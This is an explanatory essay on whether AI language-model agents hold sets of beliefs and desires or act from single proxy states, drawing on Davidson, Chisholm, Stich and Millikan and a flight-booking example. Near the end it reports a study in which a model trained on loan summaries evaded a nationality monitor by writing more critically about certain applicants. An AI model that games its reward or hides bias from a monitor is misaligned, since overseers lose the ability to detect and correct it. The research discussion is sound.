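# Attributing sets of beliefs and desires to AI agents

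## Beliefs, desires and the AI agents they are ascribed to

People usually explain what someone does by citing what that person believes and wants. For example, a woman crosses the road because she wants coffee and believes that the café opposite is open. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now book travel, repair software and play bargaining games, which invites the same kind of explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations are ever literally true of an AI system. Human action generally depends on many beliefs and desires at once, but a machine might produce the same action from something much simpler, a single internal state that happens to give the right result in familiar cases. Experiments can partly answer the narrower question of which is true of a given AI system.

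### Propositional attitudes

Belief and desire are the standard examples of a *propositional attitude*, a mental state directed at a proposition. A proposition is, roughly, what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, a farmer might hope that it will rain tomorrow, a bride might fear that it will, and a forecaster might believe that it will.

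A *belief* represents how things are and guides action in light of what the agent wants. A *desire*, which AI researchers mostly call a "goal", disposes an agent to do whatever would, according to its beliefs, bring about some outcome. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, the two differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. If the trains are not running, someone's belief that they are is false and ought to change, whereas a desire for them to run is not false but goes unsatisfied until the world changes.

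Beliefs also come in degrees, called *credences*, which are written as probabilities between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks there is a one in four chance of rain. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), which gives this example, also covers *utility*, the corresponding number for desire. Utility is less well defined than credence, because strength of desire has no obvious absolute scale, and a utility may represent little more than which of two outcomes the agent prefers. An *intention* is the attitude of being set on doing something, such as having lunch soon.

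Beliefs and desires explain action together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent who desires E, believes that doing A would lead to E, and has no overriding desire to the contrary will typically form an intention to do A. Suppose Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at the party. Anyone who knows both facts will predict that Jay will stay home, but neither fact alone gives them any particular reason to.

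The qualification about overriding desires makes it harder to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour alone. If a thirsty man believes there is a drink in the fridge but stays on the couch, we can say he must want to stay there more than he wants the drink. That is often true, but we could give the same kind of explanation whenever a prediction fails.

Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein and Anscombe held that beliefs and desires make sense of an action but don't cause it. Since Donald Davidson's work, most philosophers have held that they do cause it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Of the two views, the causal one gives experimenters something to test, because if a belief helps to cause an action, changing the belief should sometimes change the action.

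### An agent that books a flight

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to get her to a meeting in another city on Thursday. The agent can use her email and the booking sites of a rail company and an airline. After it buys a train ticket, a news alert reports a rail strike. The agent cancels the ticket and books a flight.

There are two ways to explain why an AI agent books a user a flight when a strike threatens their train. The first is how anybody would explain a human assistant's choice. The agent believes that the strike will stop the train and that the flight will land in time, and it wants the user to be at the meeting. A full explanation would need much more than this, since no single belief predicts an action without others. The second is that training has left the system with a habit of booking a flight when the word "strike" appears near a rail booking. In that case a single internal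 state produces the action, and nothing in the system represents the meeting or the user's attendance. Both explanations fit the booking, so telling them apart requires testing other cases, such as one in which the meeting has moved online, or looking inside the system.

Identifying the topics represented inside an AI system isn't enough to establish what it believes or desires. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a network, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even identifying the whole proposition doesn't establish the system's attitude towards it. An internal state that represents the trains as cancelled could be a belief, a goal, or a supposition the system is using to work out what would follow.

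Whether AI agents have beliefs and desires has practical consequences. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, note that evaluators have to presuppose beliefs to define or measure deception. An agent that tells a user no trains are running when some are has made a mistake if it believed what it said, and may have deceived the user if it did not. If it has no beliefs, neither description fits. The difference between belief and desire also matters to safety researchers, since a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. On some theories of harm, to be harmed is to have one's desires frustrated. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give this as a reason to care whether language models have desires, while allowing that moral status may require more, perhaps full consciousness.

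### How a language model works

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one). Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns one probability to "mat" and another to "banana". To write at length, the software picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Between input and output, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of computation. At first the list for "cat" carries information only about that word. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "sat" might come to encode that the verb's subject is a cat. A further step in each layer refines the result. The model computes its prediction from the last layer's lists.

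A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same, whoever is using the model. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, and they differ with every input. Its *context window* is the text it can take into account at one time, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. An *instance* is a model together with the text in one particular context window. Thousands of people may be using one model at the same moment, each through a separate instance.

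Training normally has two phases. In the first, the model predicts how existing texts continue, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each attempt to improve the predictions. After enough training, a model given the opening of *Anna Karenina* up to "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own" assigns a high probability to "way". In the second, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and further training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely.

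Neither phase aims directly at beliefs or desires. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the first phase directly pressures a model only to find plausible continuations of text, not to represent the world or track truth. They add that representing the world could be an efficient way to do this, since a model that had learned some physics would better predict the next word of a physics textbook. Something similar holds for desires. Raters reward answers that look helpful, but the training procedure alone does not show whether a model gives such answers because it has acquired a goal of helping or a very large number of useful habits.

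A language model becomes an *agent* when other software acts on the text it writes. For example, the model writes a request to search for flights, a program runs the search and adds the results to the context window, and the model continues from there, perhaps for hundreds of steps. Coding agents break a large task into smaller ones, often by first writing a plan as a list, which they then follow. They write code across several files, run tests, and revise the plan when the tests fail.

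### Stored and active attitudes

People still believe that Paris is the capital of France when they are asleep. Philosophers call this a *dispositional* or standing belief, in contrast to an *occurrent* belief, which is active in a person's current thinking. Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks, where the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations would encode occurrent ones.

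The mapping is helpful, but the travel agent doesn't fit it neatly. The model could have learned during training that strikes stop trains, and stored this in its weights. It could not have stored the news of this Thursday's strike there, because the news came months after training ended. The news reached the agent as text in the context window, and it affects what the agent does only through the activations that the network computes from that text. Between steps, the news is stored, in a way, but in the context window rather than in the weights. Deleting the alert and anything the agent later wrote about it would leave the agent with no trace of the strike.

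Some philosophers would say that this disqualifies the stored part. Grace Helton has argued that nobody believes something unless they are able to give it up when faced with strong evidence. A model's weights do not change while people use it, so whatever the weights hold would fail this test. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do adjust to evidence inside the context window. A model given a few worked examples in the prompt will often do better on the next case, and in one study an early model, GPT-2, improved with more examples much as an ideal statistical reasoner would. If they are right, a language model could have occurrent beliefs even if Helton's argument rules out dispositional ones. Occurrent beliefs may be enough for the travel agent, since it would have acquired the belief in question that morning.

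### Interpretationism and representationalism

What would make it true that the agent believes the trains are cancelled? Most of the literature on AI works with two answers.

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them explains its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that the view does not require the system to be intelligent or conscious, or to have a particular neuron or other internal part that corresponds to a belief. Some versions add a condition of rationality. Smolin and Wilder quote a version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman that requires the system's actions to be sufficiently predictable on the hypothesis that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires.

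Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. One can apply the laws of physics, as when predicting a diver's path to the water. One can assume that the thing will work as designed. Or one can take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means ascribing beliefs and desires to the thing and predicting that it will act sensibly given them. On Dennett's view, a thing has beliefs if the intentional stance captures, fairly simply and accurately, patterns that are hard to see in the other two ways, and there is nothing more to having beliefs than this. Dennett accepted that a good enough chess program therefore believes things about its opponent and wants to protect its queen.

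According to *representationalism*, a stricter view that Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, a system that believes something must have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. The system can, for instance, use that state to make inferences and to work out how to get what it wants. Merely carrying information is not enough. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so guide them down, away from oxygen-rich water that is toxic to them. Dretske was willing to say that the magnets represent a direction, but not that the bacteria have beliefs. He thought that beliefs require an integrated set of such states, some of them acquired through learning.

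An imaginary case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between interpretationism and representationalism. Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction, steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. An interpretationist who has watched him for a while will say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, whatever is in his head. A representationalist may well expect that he believes this, but could still be proved wrong by what is in his head.

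The two views therefore lead researchers to look for different evidence. An interpretationist looks at behaviour over a wide range of circumstances and worries when the pattern breaks. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give the analogy of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor will start to suspect that the student has memorised the answers. But a failure can have other causes, including limits closer to poor eyesight than to bad arithmetic. Language models, for example, have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", largely because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters.

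Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs and desires to language models, because a slight change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. If the travel agent rebooks when the alert mentions a "strike" but does nothing when it mentions "industrial action", explaining its behaviour in terms of beliefs loses most of its value. Goldstein and Levinstein also raise the point that an agent gets its goals from the user's instructions. That seems to matter little, since a human assistant also books flights because somebody asked.

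A representationalist will want to examine the activations. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the usual method. Researchers list the functions characteristic of belief, of desire and of intention, then pick out a candidate state inside the model and see which functions it performs. If the state satisfies exactly one of the lists, they conclude that it is an attitude of that kind. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models will be easier for the representationalist to judge than for the interpretationist, since researchers can inspect everything that goes on inside a model. That may be optimistic, because researchers can read billions of numbers without knowing what they represent. Instability also remains a problem when researchers look inside the model. If an internal state guides behaviour under one wording of the prompt but not under another,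 it is doubtful that the state plays the role of a belief.

Philosophers have not agreed on whether AI agents have beliefs and desires. According to *AI Wellbeing (2025)*, almost all the leading theories suggest that agents built on language models can have them. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that the models represent the world, but only inconclusive evidence that they have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire require. There is more agreement that the question can be discussed without first settling whether AI systems are conscious. *Three frameworks for AI mentality (2026)*, for example, sets consciousness aside and treats belief and desire as "shallow" concepts, which depend relatively little on how a system works inside. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel also holds that deep architecture is irrelevant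 to belief, but he counts conscious experience, along with behaviour, among the facts that determine what someone believes.

### Quasi-beliefs

Most philosophers do not accept that being interpretable in the right way is enough for belief, so any claim about what an AI model "believes" can turn into an argument about whether it believes anything. To avoid this problem, David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the systems that people converse with as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a *quasi-belief* that the trains are cancelled if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes they are cancelled. An interpretationist would offer the same condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are ever real beliefs.

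Chalmers himself calls quasi-beliefs "cheap". A Roomba robot vacuum cleaner has them if it carries a map, because one can interpret it as believing that the flat has a certain shape and desiring to cover the floor. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we learn little about language models in particular from a term that applies so widely. Congdon also argues that a single prompt, such as an instruction to play a villain, can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, and that something so easily displaced looks more like a prediction about the context than a psychological state. Chalmers answers worries of this kind by saying that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for interpretation to get started, even if behaviour in some areas is too erratic to support any ascription.

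If we ascribe quasi-beliefs to the travel agent, we don't have to decide whether it *really* believes that the trains are cancelled. We still have to find out whether predicting its bookings requires a quasi-belief about the trains, another about the flight and a quasi-desire about the meeting, or whether a single reaction to the word "strike" predicts them just as well.

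## Why a single belief or desire predicts no action

Serious philosophers have defended the idea that one belief could account for one characteristic pattern of behaviour. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) treated believing something as, roughly, being disposed to behave in certain ways. In Ryle's example, a gardener who expects rain leaves the watering can in the toolshed, keeps a coat handy and beds out more seedlings. On this view, expecting rain consists in having these tendencies, so there is no need to look for a further state behind them. If Ryle were right, anyone who knew what the gardener believed would know roughly what the gardener was going to do. Chisholm's *Perceiving* and Peter Geach's *Mental Acts*, both published in 1957, raised what is now the standard objection to definitions of this kind.

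### The objection to behavioural definitions

Geach objected that Ryle had taken the gardener's wishes for granted. A resentful servant who wanted the garden to fail could expect rain just as confidently and do nothing on Ryle's list. Geach also mentioned Samuel Johnson's penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter. If Johnson stood there bareheaded waiting for a shower, he was acting on an expectation of rain, but no onlooker could have recognised this without knowing that he wanted to do penance. Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, quotes the passage and adds the converse point that we cannot predict what people will do from what they want unless we also know how they think they can get it.

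Philosophers now usually make the argument with an umbrella:

1. A belief leads to an action only given some desire. A woman who believes it is raining takes her umbrella if she wants to stay dry, and leaves it if she would enjoy getting wet.
2. A desire leads to an action only given some belief. Wanting to stay dry gives her no reason to take the umbrella if she thinks the sky is clear, or that the umbrella is broken.
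3. Even a matching belief and desire may not be enough, because other attitudes can intervene. She may want both hands free, or believe that a friend is coming to collect her by car.
4. So no belief or desire predicts an action by itself, and a prediction from any two of them assumes something about the rest.

The apparent exceptions to the first premise rely on a desire we have assumed. If we learn that someone believes the building is on fire, we can predict that they will leave without being told what they want, but only because we assume that they, like nearly everyone, want not to burn. Ryle's readers similarly assumed that the gardener cared about the garden.

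Chisholm asked a more ambitious question than the one raised by Ryle's gardener, namely whether anyone could define belief, or any similar attitude, without using psychological terms. Chisholm thought expectation offered the best hope, and so took the case of Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. Perhaps this just means that Jones is in a bodily state that would be "fulfilled" if he met her there in that time, or "disrupted" if he did not, where psychologists could define the two words in terms of reinforcement and surprise.

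But if Jones meets his aunt and takes her for someone else, nothing is fulfilled, so we have to add that he believes it is her. If he meets her at the railway station but thinks he is at the bus terminal, he may well be surprised to see her, so we have to add that he has the right beliefs about where he is. If he isn't concerned about her and hurries through, he may feel neither fulfilment nor surprise, so we have to add that he is looking for her. Even then, a more pressing desire might distract him. Each addition brings in another belief or desire, and the definition was supposed to do without both.

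In a footnote, Chisholm raises the same objection to R. B. Braithwaite's proposal that people believe something if, when it matters, they act in a way that will tend to get them what they want if it is true, and will not if it is false. People have gone over Niagara Falls correctly believing that the water at the foot was deep and wanting to survive, but in ways that did not tend to keep them alive. Presumably some of their other beliefs were false, such as what they thought deep water would do for them.

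### Two definitions that mention each other

In *Inquiry*, Stalnaker (1984) accepts that we cannot define either belief or desire without the other, and defines them together. Someone desires that P if they are disposed to do things that would help bring P about if their beliefs were true. Someone believes that P if they are disposed to do things that would help satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. Including the other beliefs lets the definition cover the daredevil who goes over Niagara Falls, whose method would have satisfied the wish to survive if all of the daredevil's beliefs had been true. Braithwaite's definition required only that one belief be true.

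Each definition uses the word that the other defines. This is a problem for Ryle's purposes, since nobody can translate talk of belief into talk of behaviour if the translation keeps mentioning desire. It matters much less to someone who accepts that belief and desire are real states and wants to know what they do. Place compares them with the quantities in Ohm's law, which states that the current through a wire is the voltage divided by the resistance. Twelve volts will drive three amps through four ohms but only one amp through twelve ohms. We cannot predict the current from the voltage alone, but no one considers voltage suspect for that reason.

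The logician Frank Ramsey devised a technique for removing the circularity, and David Lewis applied it to mental states. We write everything our theory claims about belief and desire as one sentence, T(belief, desire). We then replace the two words with variables, to get "there are an *x* and a *y* such that T(*x*, *y*)". The sentence now contains no mental words, and we can define belief as whatever plays the part of *x* and desire as whatever plays the part of *y*. This is like solving simultaneous equations. The equations *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 4 each contain both unknowns, but together they give *x* = 7 and *y* = 3.

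Stalnaker's two definitions seem to allow many combinations of beliefs and desires for the same action, much as *x* + *y* = 10 on its own has endlessly many solutions. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella. She may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, or she may believe that carrying an umbrella brings on rain and want to get wet. Either way, her action would satisfy her desires if her beliefs were true. Watching her for longer would help, but sufficiently odd beliefs can be made to fit almost anything she does next. So I think the definitions' circularity is harmless if they are meant to describe how belief and desire work together, but harmful if they are supposed to settle *which* beliefs and desires someone has.

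Stalnaker avoids this circle by adding another condition on belief. According to Stanley's *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, he holds that beliefs also *indicate* things, as a tree's rings indicate its age. Under optimal conditions, someone believes that P only if P is true, and because it is true. The woman's state normally arises when rain is coming, so it is a belief about rain. She would not normally be in a state that indicates that umbrellas cause rain, because they don't.

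This helps, but the theory relies heavily on the phrase "optimal conditions". Stanley quotes Barry Loewer's requirement that it be possible to specify the conditions without mentioning any other beliefs. That is difficult, because a woman who sees dark clouds will not come to believe that rain is coming if she already believes that the clouds are smoke. Stanley also doubts the view of content that goes with the theory. For Stalnaker, what someone believes is determined by which possible situations it rules out, and a mathematical truth rules out none. On this view, there is only one mathematical truth, and anyone who knows that 0 = 0 knows it.

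### Davidson's stronger thesis

So far the argument requires only that beliefs and desires come in small groups. Davidson goes much further in "Mental Events", a 1970 essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), which considers how a behaviourist might define believing that there is life on Mars. Perhaps a man believes it if he produces the sound "Yes" on hearing the sound "Is there life on Mars?" But that shows what he believes only if he understands English, makes the sound intentionally, and means it as an answer. However many conditions we add, we need another, and it is always mental. Davidson concludes that beliefs and desires affect behaviour only by way of further beliefs, desires and other attitudes, "without limit".

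Davidson then compares ascribing beliefs with measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. Unless this holds for rods generally, we cannot make sense of assigning a length to any one of them. Similarly, we can ascribe a belief to a person only as part of a theory of what they believe, want and intend overall, and the theory has to make the person fairly consistent. But Davidson thinks beliefs also depend on one another in a way that lengths do not, because what a belief is about comes from its place in a pattern of beliefs.

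According to a later essay, "Thought and Talk", someone who wonders whether a gun is loaded must believe such things as that guns are weapons and fairly durable objects. Davidson doesn't require a particular list, but he thinks there must be a great many beliefs of this sort. The essay also asks whether some of the ancients really believed that the earth was flat, since they may not have been thinking about the earth at all if they didn't believe it was a large, solid body that circles a hot star. Many people will say that of course they were, since they were standing on it. That answer relies on a causal connection with the thing itself, much as Stalnaker does, and it suggests that what someone's beliefs are about doesn't depend only on how those beliefs fit together.

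Davidson's *Rational Animals* discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat, fails to see it swerve, and barks up an oak tree. Malcolm thought we could say the dog believes the cat went up that oak. According to a summary on the blog Notes from the Wired, Davidson replies by asking whether the dog also believes the cat went up the oldest tree around, supposing the oak is the oldest. It is hard to know what would count as an answer. Davidson holds that having any beliefs about trees requires many general beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water, and we have little reason to credit the dog with those. However, these arguments may show only that English has no sentence that exactly captures what the dog believes, which would not mean that the dog believes nothing.

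### Mrs T

The best-known test of Davidson's idea concerns someone who lost the right network of beliefs. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes Mrs T, a real woman who worked for Stich's family. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President McKinley in 1901 shocked her. In her seventies her memory began to fail, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She forgot recent elections, then what a president does, then who George Washington was. Some weeks before her death, when someone asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still answer that he had been assassinated, but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether she herself had died.

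Stich reports that nearly everyone who heard the story said she did not believe that McKinley was assassinated. This is awkward for theories on which a belief is a sentence stored in the head, identified only by how it *would* interact with other states. Stich imagines the sentences on a small screen, with the disease gradually erasing them until almost nothing is left but "McKinley was assassinated". If we could restore the others, that sentence would combine with them just as it used to, so these theories imply that she still has the belief.

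In milder cases, it is less clear whether someone holds a given belief. Stich's eight-year-old son would say that E = mc². Stich was inclined to think that the boy's belief was very different from the one a physicist expresses in the same words, although the boy might only need to learn more physics to share the physicist's belief, without any change in the state he already had. Stich also imagines future scientists whose theory of hydrogen is radically unlike ours. People tend to answer both yes and no when asked whether these scientists share our belief that the *Hindenburg* exploded because it was full of hydrogen.

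It may be a mistake to look for a sharp answer. Schwitzgebel argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that there are in-between cases, where it is not quite right either to say that someone believes something or to deny it. Mrs T could be an in-between case close to non-belief, since she has only one of the many dispositions that normally go with the belief. Stich's informal polling may also be weak evidence. Hewson tested how ordinary people tell beliefs apart and found, contrary to Stich, that they favour a narrow account, on which what someone believes does not depend on their surroundings. This does not directly overturn the verdict about Mrs T, because she is missing beliefs rather than anything in her surroundings, but it is a reason to be careful with claims about what everyone finds obvious.

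### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People often use the word *holism* for three different claims, all of which Davidson accepts.

*Evidential holism* is the claim that evidence supports attitudes in sets rather than one at a time. We cannot tell what Johnson expected without some idea of what he wanted. The same problem arises with words. Chisholm imagines a German speaker, Karl, who says yes when asked "Hund?" in front of a fox. Karl may have mistaken the fox for a dog, or he may use the word for foxes too. *Toward a formal representation of radical interpretation* (Flaten, 2020) explains that Davidson concluded that an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of what speakers believe or what their words mean has to work out both at the same time.

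Mrs T's case supports *content holism*, the claim that what a belief is about depends on which other beliefs its owner has.

*Joint dependence* is the claim that the effects of beliefs and desires on action depend on one another. Suppose the woman takes her umbrella whenever *p* × *w* × *v* is greater than *c*. Here *p* is her credence that it will rain, *w* is her credence that the umbrella will keep her dry if it does, *v* is how much she cares about staying dry, and *c* is the nuisance of carrying it. If *p* is 0.6, *w* is 0.9, *v* is 10 and *c* is 2, the product is 5.4 and she takes it. If her credence in rain falls to 0.1, the product is 0.9 and she leaves it at home. If she does not care at all about staying dry, *v* is 0, and no change in her credence in rain will affect what she does.

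None of these claims simply follows from another. A bank vault may need two keys, but each key has its shape regardless of the other, so the keys depend on each other for their effect without anything like content holism. A doctor may need several tests to interpret any one of them, although the patient's illness does not consist in how the tests fit together. So Chisholm and Geach can be right that a belief alone produces no action even if Davidson is wrong about where beliefs get their content.

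Mrs T's remark about McKinley would normally be good evidence of a belief, but her other answers undermine it. Her stored sentence has almost no effect on what she does, because it has nothing left to combine with. Neither fact settles whether the sentence still means what it used to. An AI travel agent could fail in a similar way if it reported that the trains were cancelled but kept recommending the 9.15. We would then doubt that it believed the report, whichever theory of content we held.

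### Some other beliefs, or a great many?

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), object that the usual arguments establish much less than holists suppose. Nobody can be a sibling unless somebody else is too, but it does not follow that there must be hundreds of siblings. Likewise, having one belief may require having others without requiring very many. They use *anatomism* for the view that one belief requires at least some others, and *atomism* for the view that a belief could in principle exist alone, with its content fixed by a connection to something in the world.

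They also point out an ambiguity in the claim that believing one thing requires believing others. It could mean that one must have *particular* other beliefs. Perhaps nobody can believe that McKinley was assassinated without believing that he died. Or it could mean only that one must have some other beliefs, no matter which. Davidson refuses to give a list and seems committed only to the weaker reading with regard to any particular belief, though he adds that one must have many other beliefs.

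Yen's *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration* sets out Fodor and Lepore's argument that anatomism ends in holism, so that if a belief requires a few others, it requires all of them. If some of a belief's connections to other beliefs help to fix its content, we need a principled way to tell those connections from the rest. Philosophers traditionally did this by saying that some truths are *analytic*, or true by virtue of meaning, as "bachelors are unmarried" is supposed to be. But W. V. Quine persuaded many philosophers that there is no principled line between analytic truths and others. Without one, it seems every connection must count. Two people who disagreed about anything would then share no beliefs, and nobody could change their mind about one thing without changing the content of everything else they believed. Fodor thought this was a good reason to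 be an atomist.

One reply, which Yen discusses, is a non-holistic anatomism, on which some connections fix content and others do not. *Holophobia* argues that we can block the more radical kinds of holism without a full distinction between analytic truths and others, as long as a given thinker *treats* some claims as analytic and others as not. Someone might readily give up the belief that assassins are usually men, for example, but refuse to count anything as an assassination if nobody died. *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (Pessin 1995) accepts that holism has, in principle, the problems Fodor and Lepore describe, but argues that it avoids them in practice. Two people might never have exactly the same belief about rain, for instance, but their beliefs could still be similar enough for each to predict when the other will take an umbrella.

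The inference from "no principled line" to "everything counts" is doubtful. No principled line separates bald people from everyone else, yet not everyone is bald. It seems clear enough that Mrs T had to know something about death and did not have to know McKinley's middle name, even if we cannot say exactly where the requirements stop.

### Could a system have a small set?

If we require only that a belief and a desire depend on each other for their effects, the set can be very small. A robot that represents whether a door is open, and that can have either the kitchen or the bedroom as its destination, already has something like such a pair. Chisholm allowed that some simple expectations of infants and animals might be definable without psychological terms, in which case explaining them would not require a network of other attitudes.

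Under content holism, how much else an agent must believe to hold a given belief depends on what the belief is about. Believing that a door is open may take very little, while believing that a president was assassinated takes some grasp of death, killing and politics. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an intermediate case, Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could work out the state of each of the sixty-four squares from the model's activations. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, so no single square determines which moves are legal. The model therefore has to combine its representations of several squares to identify legal moves. But it has no beliefs about discs, players or winning, and it is not obvious that it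 wants anything. A follower of Davidson would probably deny that it believes a square is black, though an atomist need not.

Unlike Mrs T, general-purpose language models can answer thousands of questions about McKinley, assassination and death, so it would be strange to deny them beliefs on the ground that they have too few. It is less clear whether the states behind those answers work together when a model acts. An AI travel agent may be able to explain how a rail strike affects trains and still not use any of that when it cancels a ticket.

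## How a belief-desire complex differs from a single proxy state

A travel agent that understands strikes can make the same booking as one that only reacts to the word "strike". To tell them apart, we need to work out what each would do in other cases.

A *belief-desire complex* is a set of beliefs and desires that jointly produce an agent's actions, so that the effect of each depends on the others. To have one, a system needs at least one state that represents how things are and another that disposes it towards some outcome, and each must be able to change while the other stays the same. A *single proxy state* is one internal state, such as a detected cue or a habit, that produces the same behaviour as a complex would in familiar cases, but without one part that varies with what the agent believes and another that varies with what it wants. A proxy state could still involve millions of numbers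 in a neural network, and one pattern of numbers could encode many beliefs, as one map records the positions of many streets.

### When the flight is worth the money

Suppose the flight costs 60 more than the train and always arrives on time. Getting the user to her meeting on time is worth *V* to the agent, and getting her there late is worth nothing. The agent's credence that the train will be on time is *p*. If the train costs *c*, taking it is worth *pV* − *c* on average, while the flight is worth *V* − *c* − 60. The flight is therefore the better choice when

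*V*(1 − *p*) > 60.

The left-hand side is what the agent expects to lose by relying on the train. An agent with a credence about the train and a desire about the meeting can compare that loss with the extra fare. A rival agent has only a strike detector, a state that switches on when the word "strike" appears in a travel alert. It books the flight if the detector is on and the train otherwise.

| Situation | *V* | *p* | *V*(1 − *p*) | Complex books | Strike detector books |
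|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on her line | 100 | 0.2 | 80 | Flight | Flight |
| No strike | 100 | 0.9 | 10 | Train | Train |
| Strike on her line, meeting optional | 50 | 0.2 | 40 | Train | Flight |
| Strike in another region | 100 | 0.9 | 10 | Train | Flight |
| Flood on her line | 100 | 0.2 | 80 | Flight | Train |

The two agents agree in the first two cases. If training had included only cases like these, both agents would have earned the same rewards, and nobody could tell from the record which one training had produced. They disagree in the other three cases, where the detector wastes the user's money or makes her late. When the meeting is optional, for example, the detector spends 60 to avoid an expected loss of 40.

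The table also shows the same joint dependence as the umbrella example. A fall in *p* from 0.9 to 0.2 changes the booking from train to flight when *V* is 100, but no change in *p* would do so when *V* is 50, because *V*(1 − *p*) can then never exceed 50. Likewise, raising *V* from 50 to 100 changes the booking if *p* is 0.2, but if *p* is 0.9, *V* would have to exceed 600 before the agent booked a flight.

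We could learn more by asking the most extra the agent would pay for the flight. With *V* at 100, bad news about the train should raise this amount from 10 to 80. With *V* at 50, the same news should raise it from 5 to 40. Halving the value of the meeting halves the effect of the news, which is a much more specific prediction than just saying that the two interact.

However, one wrong booking would not show that the agent lacks the complex, because *p* is the agent's own credence, not the true probability. An agent that books a flight because of a strike in another region may have misread the map and so believe that the user's train will probably be late. In that case, the complex predicts the flight. We could check whether the same mistake affects the agent's other decisions, such as whether it also warns the user's colleague not to use that line.

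### Cue detectors, habits and pushmi-pullyu representations

The strike detector resembles a well-known earlier program, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist and Block (1981) describes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. The program searches the user's input for keywords, which Weizenbaum had ranked. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so if someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", the program prints one of its stock questions about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some of what language models do may have a similar explanation. According to Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, models vary widely in whether they reason about a harmful request before refusing it or have only learned a proxy that triggers refusal.

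A *habit* links a situation to an action that has worked in that situation before. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door open. They suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that is some evidence of a habit. Psychologists similarly make a reward worthless and see whether an animal still works for it.

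A habit can look like a plan. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model when applicants of certain nationalities did well, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to hide its bias, or it might have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but that finding out would take further investigation.

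The third kind of single state is harder to tell from a complex, because it does represent something. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some representations both describe how things are and direct what to do. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call means both that there is food here and that they should come and eat it. Millikan assumes that the chicks do not infer that they should go from a belief about the food and a desire to eat. The call leads straight to the action, and where they go varies with where the food is.

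Millikan considers a *pushmi-pullyu representation* more primitive than a belief or a desire, rather than a combination of the two. Neither a belief nor a desire leads to action alone, so an animal that has either must already be capable of some practical reasoning. Separating beliefs from desires lets the animal store facts it has no use for yet and keep a goal it does not yet know how to reach.

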